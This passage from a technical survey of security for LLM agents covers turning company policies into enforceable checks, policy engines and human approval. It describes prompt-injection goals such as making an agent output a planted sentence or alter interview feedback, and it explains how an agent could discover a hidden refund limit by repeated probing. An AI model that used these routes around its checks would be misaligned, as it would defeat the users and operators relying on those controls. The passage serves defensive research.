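In other words, some true statement about the blocked prompts has no proof that the checker can verify. The argument adapts a version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem:

1. Let x be a blocked prompt, and let T be the statement "every program that outputs x is longer than n bits". There are only finitely many programs of n bits or fewer, so T is true for infinitely many blocked prompts.
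2. Write a program that goes through all blocked prompts and all possible proofs until it finds a proof of T for some x, and then outputs that x.
3. The program has to store the number n, which takes about log₂ n bits, and the rest of its code has a fixed length. If n is a million, storing it takes about 20 bits. For a large enough n, the whole program is shorter than n bits.
4. If the program ever found a proof, it would be a short program that outputs x, and T would be false. So the checker can never verify a proof of T.

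T is about how long a program must be to print a prompt, not whether the prompt is harmful or whether the system would block it. The proof starts by assuming that x is a prompt the policy blocks. It therefore doesn't support Vassilev's conclusion that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy. The theorem also holds for a filter that rejects every prompt, and that filter lets no harmful ones through. A mail gateway that allows only company addresses doesn't have to prove anything about prompts either.

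A second theorem covers real systems, which limit prompt length. Its proof has an additional problem. In one of its two cases, T is false for every blocked prompt, and Vassilev counts the checker's failure to prove a false statement as satisfying the theorem.

NIST's practical advice is sensible anyway. NIST recommends that companies keep searching for new attacks, update their guardrails when they find one, and limit the damage from the attacks they miss. The experiments by Nasr and colleagues and by Kurakin and colleagues support this advice much better than the theorem does.

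## Writing policies that a program can enforce

External checks have held up better than prompts and filters against adaptive attacks, but they enforce only the rules people write for them. A company's policy usually starts as prose for employees, who can fill its gaps with common sense. Somebody has to turn that prose into conditions a program can evaluate, and some sentences can't be converted without changing their meaning.

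### From a sentence to a rule

*Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She et al., 2026) gives the example of a typical business rule that requires approval for refunds above $50. An engineer could translate this rule in four steps.

1. Find the regulated actions. The refund tool is the obvious one, but the agent may also be able to return money by issuing a gift card or cancelling an order.
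2. Name the facts the rule needs, and a source for each. The amount is in the proposed call, and earlier refunds are in the payment database. The approval has to come from a record that the agent can't write to.
3. Write the condition. In simplified notation:

```
deny refund(order, amount)
  when amount + already_refunded(order) > 50
  and  no unused approval for this order and amount
```

4. Test it on cases that should pass and cases that should fail. A $50 refund passes and a $51 refund fails. An $80 refund passes with an approval for that order but fails with an approval for a different one. After one $30 refund, a second on the same order fails. If the database doesn't respond, the refund should also fail.

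The original sentence doesn't specify whether refunds on one order add up, so the engineer has to ask.

The second step is easy to get wrong. In an airline test by Hong and colleagues, the tool for cancelling a ticket took only a ticket number, so they added a customer number that a check could compare with the ticket's owner. The harness should take that number from the customer's login, for the same reason that Redpanda's gateway doesn't let the agent choose the client.

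The policy "do not share anything that would embarrass a client" applies to almost every email, shared file and reply. Applying it requires knowing which client the text concerns, what the recipient already knows, and whether the client would be embarrassed, and no database contains that last fact.

The company could substitute narrower rules, such as blocking files marked "client confidential" and holding any outside email that names a client. These rules would miss an email that says "the retailer we advise is about to fail an audit" and would hold many harmless ones. Hong and colleagues describe a similar substitution, where a rule against offering compensation unless the customer explicitly asks becomes a block on the compensation tools until the customer's reply exactly matches the word "compensation". A program can enforce that, but the tools would stay blocked for a customer who writes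 "I want my money back".

The rest of the rule needs a model's judgement, though code can limit what depends on it. *Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a policy engine from Google in which code fixes the permitted actions and recipients, and a language model answers a yes-or-no question about specific pieces of text. For this rule, the question might be "Would anything in this email embarrass Acme?" An attacker who fools the model still can't change the recipient, but if the recipient is a legitimate outsider, Acme's only protection is the model's answer.

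Hong and colleagues found that code could enforce 93 of 126 requirements (74%) in the policies of three agents, mostly with simple checks. The rest concerned tone, made-up information, the order of a procedure, or common sense. The share could be lower for a real company's policies, because two of these three were unusually precise and a language model wrote the third. Only seven of the 80 agent safety benchmarks they reviewed stated requirements that anyone could verify.

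Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026), in *POLICYGUIDE*, found that a program using only the arguments of a call could check 14 of 43 customer service rules for an airline, none of 28 for a shop and 1 of 50 for a phone company. These counts are compatible with the 74% because the checks by Hong and colleagues can also look up records, and much of the work of checking a rule is supplying the facts it depends on.

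### Who writes the rules

For *LEANGUARD*, a language model drafted rules from the policies of the same three businesses and the researchers corrected them, ending with 45 rules in 583 lines of code. No call that the rules forbade ran. Still, a model acting as judge found an executed call that broke the written policy in 5.6% of conversations, compared with 9.7% without the guard. Some of these findings may be the judge's mistakes, but the judge also considered parts of the policy that the rules left out. The researchers proved mathematically that their program applies the rules as written, but not that the rules match the policy.

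A model can also do the whole translation from written policy to enforceable rules. In *ActPlane* (2026), a coding agent translated 607 policies from software projects for about three cents each, compared with an estimated $11 per rule for an engineer. The program that processes the rules catches syntax errors, but a valid rule can still be wrong. *Executable Governance for AI* (2025) warns that ambiguous or context-dependent wording can lead to incomplete or incorrect rules. Kholkar and Ahuja found that omissions are also common.

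One safeguard is to have a model translate the finished rules back into English and compare the result with the original. *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (2026) reports that this check caught 26 of 31 remaining errors. It missed rules that dropped a condition or named the wrong object but stayed close to the original wording. For example, it could miss a refund rule that lost its exception for approved refunds.

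Palumbo and colleagues recommend checking that every requirement has a rule and that every rule is based on a requirement. *ToolGuardian* (2026) recommends test scenarios written by independent authors. It also recommends mutation tests, in which an engineer deliberately breaks a rule, for example by changing 50 to 500, to see whether the tests catch the error.

Sapien, like Progent, has a model write a new policy for each request before the agent reads anything. The policy can require actions to happen in a particular order. If a user asks to "refund the person who sent me money last week", the agent must first list the transactions, and may then send money only to a sender and in an amount that appear in that list.

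Tiffany and colleagues tested these policies by assuming that an attacker knew the policy and completely controlled the agent, then looking for any permitted sequence of calls that reached the attacker's goal. On AgentDojo, the policies ruled out 93% to 95% of attacks, compared with 83% to 87% for a simple list of permitted tools. On tasks from Toolathlon, a benchmark of longer tasks where the attacker's goals use the same tools as the user's, the policies ruled out 62.5% to 85.0% of attacks and the list ruled out 22.5% to 35.0%. Agents completed one to five fewer of AgentDojo's 97 tasks with a policy than without one, and each policy took 43 to 100 seconds to write.

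Some policies contained mistakes. One required the name "London Luxury Hotel" when the database contained "London Luxury", and another misnamed a parameter, which left the real one unchecked. But carelessly loose rules accounted for only 1.8% of the attacks that remained possible on AgentDojo and 16% on Toolathlon. Most of the other attacks depended on the meaning of a text.

Hong and colleagues prefer fixed rules for the whole agent, because a model that writes a policy for each task brings back the unreliability the rules were meant to remove. A user's request is also unlikely to mention a company's refund limit, so the company would need standing rules in any case.

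### PolicyGuide and policies with steps

Some policies prescribe a procedure. When a customer of the phone company has an overdue bill, the agent must confirm that it is overdue, send a payment request, tell the customer to look for it, take the payment only after the customer accepts, and then verify that the bill is paid. A check on the payment tool can stop the agent from charging too early, but it can't make the agent verify the result, because it runs only when the agent calls that tool. Much of the company's technical support involves no such call, since the agent tells customers which settings to change on their own phones.

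Kang and colleagues' PolicyGuide system uses a model to turn the policy into a workflow graph, in which each node is a step and each edge leads to a possible next step. The researchers check the graph by hand. Before each reply to the customer, a second model reads the conversation, finds the first unfinished step and gives the agent its next instruction. Ordinary code stores the position in the graph.

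The table gives the percentage of tasks that an agent running GPT-5.4 completed in all four attempts. PolicyGuard, an earlier system, uses a model to check only the calls that change data.

| System | Airline | Shop | Phone company |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guard | 46.0 | 59.6 | 19.3 |
| PolicyGuard | 58.0 | 60.5 | 20.2 |
| PolicyGuide | 62.0 | 61.4 | 61.4 |

Guidance made a large difference for the phone company, where more than half of the requirements depend on the order of steps. The gains for the shop could be due to chance.

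PolicyGuide is much better at guiding than at blocking. When the agent attempts a change that its current step doesn't authorise, PolicyGuide removes the call and sends new guidance, but then stops intercepting calls until the customer's next message. An agent that immediately repeats the call will succeed, so a company would still want a hard check on its refund limit. The guidance also costs $0.34 to $0.56 per conversation and makes conversations take more than five times as long.

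### Harm that action checks miss

An agent can do harm just by writing something false. Hong and colleagues cite a 2024 case in which Air Canada had to pay a customer whom its chatbot had misled. On AgentDojo, 36% of the attacks that Sapien's policies left open had the same goal, which was to make the agent output a particular sentence. Software can replace some of the agent's messages with templates, such as a fixed summary after a cancellation, but a template can't summarize a vendor's document.

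Permitted actions can still be harmful. In one Toolathlon task, the user wants interview feedback compiled into a file, and the attacker wants a candidate's rejection changed to "strong hire". Both actions use the same tool and the same file, so they differ only in content.

Even a correct rule can fail if the label at the source is wrong. If an employee saves the vendor's document in an internal folder that the company has labelled trusted, every later check will treat the hostile text as the company's own. Labelling everything untrusted would avoid this mistake but lead to over-tainting.

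The hardest tasks are those where untrusted text must determine the action. If a user asks an agent to add a meeting from an email, the time and title have to come from the email. A rule can limit the agent to one new event, at a time that appears in the email, with no other invitations. The sender still chooses the time and title, but the user asked for that.

When the user's tasks are in a to-do list on a web page, less of the policy can be fixed in advance. Sapien first permits only fetching the page, then has the model write further rules based on the list. Tiffany and colleagues argue that the user has delegated the choice of tasks to the page. That is reasonable if only the user can edit the page, but anyone else who can edit it can also expand the agent's permissions.

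In *MetaPermit* (Ma, Hariri and colleagues, 2026), a model answers five fixed questions about each proposed call, such as whether the user's request justifies its arguments, and fixed rules then allow or deny the call. Under static attacks, an agent running MiniMax-M2.7 completed 82.1% of AgentDojo's office tasks with MetaPermit and 82.6% without it. In AgentDyn's three environments, where tasks include useful instructions from third parties, the agent completed 17% to 36% of tasks with MetaPermit, 31% to 55% without it, and none with CaMeL.

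### Asking a person

A person can decide cases that code can't, but each approval has to be specific. In *LEANGUARD*, an approval covers one exact action, works once, and comes from a screen that the agent doesn't control. If the agent wrote the approval request itself, it could describe a harmful action as a routine one.

People who see too many approval requests may start approving them without reading, a problem known as approval fatigue. Sapien is designed to avoid this by returning denials to the agent. It blocked 233 actions over 108 Toolathlon tasks, and the agent resolved 84% of them within one retry. Sending every block to the user would have caused about two interruptions per task.

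Xu and colleagues note that other researchers describe confirmation as a scarce safety resource, but the experiments on these systems don't measure how many requests a person can review before approval stops being a safeguard. Progent's main results used automatic approval, Kolluri and colleagues assumed correct answers, and *LEANGUARD* used simulated customers. The kind of request probably matters too. A supervisor can judge an $80 refund in seconds, but has to read a whole email and know the client to judge whether the email would embarrass Acme.

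### Whether the agent should see the policy

Akidau and colleagues require an out-of-band channel that the agent can't read. One argument for hiding the policy is that an attacker could get the agent to reveal it and learn, for example, that refunds of up to $50 need no approval.

Secrecy can help somewhat, as it did for the MELON filter, but a refund limit works even if everyone knows it. Sapien's results already apply to an attacker who has the policy. A limit is also hard to hide from an agent that can test it. An agent could find a whole-dollar limit between $1 and $1,000 in about ten attempts by halving the range each time.

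The argument for showing an agent its policy is that the agent can plan within it. Sapien adds its policy to the agent's prompt. On Toolathlon tasks that the agent completed both with and without Sapien, the agent needed 19.9% fewer model calls with Sapien. Agents that could see a list of permitted tools tried a forbidden tool only once in all the AgentDojo runs. Neither result comes from comparing a visible policy with a hidden one, so part of the benefit may come from the restrictions themselves.

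Ma, Hariri and colleagues provide more direct evidence about explaining denials. They reran 70 attack cases with three kinds of response to a blocked call. "Recovered" is the share of cases with a denial in which the agent still completed the user's task.

| Response to a blocked call | Tasks completed | Recovered | Blocked more than once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specific reason | 60.0% | 50.0% | 56.3% |
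| "Tool call denied" | 52.9% | 32.5% | 70.0% |
| None | 50.0% | 34.9% | 76.7% |

The first two rows differ by only five completed tasks, which could be chance. In *LEANGUARD*, naming the broken rule and adding a hint raised task success for four of five models but lowered it from 75.9% to 71.2% for the largest. In FORGE, explaining denials also helped agents recover.

Showing the agent a complicated policy may not help it. When Kang and colleagues put the workflow graph in the agent's prompt and removed the second model, the agent completed no more of the permitted changes than it did without the graph. For the shop, the share it completed in all four attempts fell from 55.6% to 30.6%. Hong and colleagues suggest that removing rules that code already enforces could help agents follow the remaining ones, but they know of little research on this.

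The case for showing the agent a rule is stronger for ordinary limits, because the check works whether or not the agent sees the rule. Hiding makes more sense for fraud-detection patterns and confidential facts, such as which clients are under investigation. Denial messages would then have to leave out that information too.

### Using several placements together

In *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) argue that no single layer can ensure an agent's safety, because the necessary facts become available at different times. In their example, a caregiver asks a robot to visit three rooms. The first layer checks the plan against the request and the rules, such as not disturbing residents during rest periods. The second checks current conditions and cancels one visit because a clinical procedure is under way.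 The third controls the robot's movements as it drives.

If the layers work with probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃, the probability that all three work is at least

p₁ + p₂ + p₃ − 2

If each probability is 99%, the total is 97%. The total is lower than any single figure because each layer handles a different danger, so all three have to work. Bensalem and colleagues acknowledge that estimating these probabilities from an agent's runs is an open problem. They also accept that one component could perform all three checks, so their argument supports checking at three stages more than using three separate programs.

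For office agents, Hong and colleagues propose enforcing in code every rule that a company can state precisely, then using model judges for the important rules that remain. With the policy only in the prompt, GPT-5 broke at least one enforceable rule in 20% of airline tasks. With the checks added, it broke none and completed 70% of the tasks, up from 68%.

A company could apply this division to both of its rules. It would use the system prompt to explain the refund limit and to ask the agent to protect clients' reputations. A gateway would enforce the limit using the payment database, and a supervisor would approve larger refunds. For outgoing email, code would restrict the recipients, a separate model would check for embarrassing content, and a person would decide the doubtful cases.

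Extra layers help less when they share a weakness, as the two copies of one model in Huyut's simulated bank probably did.
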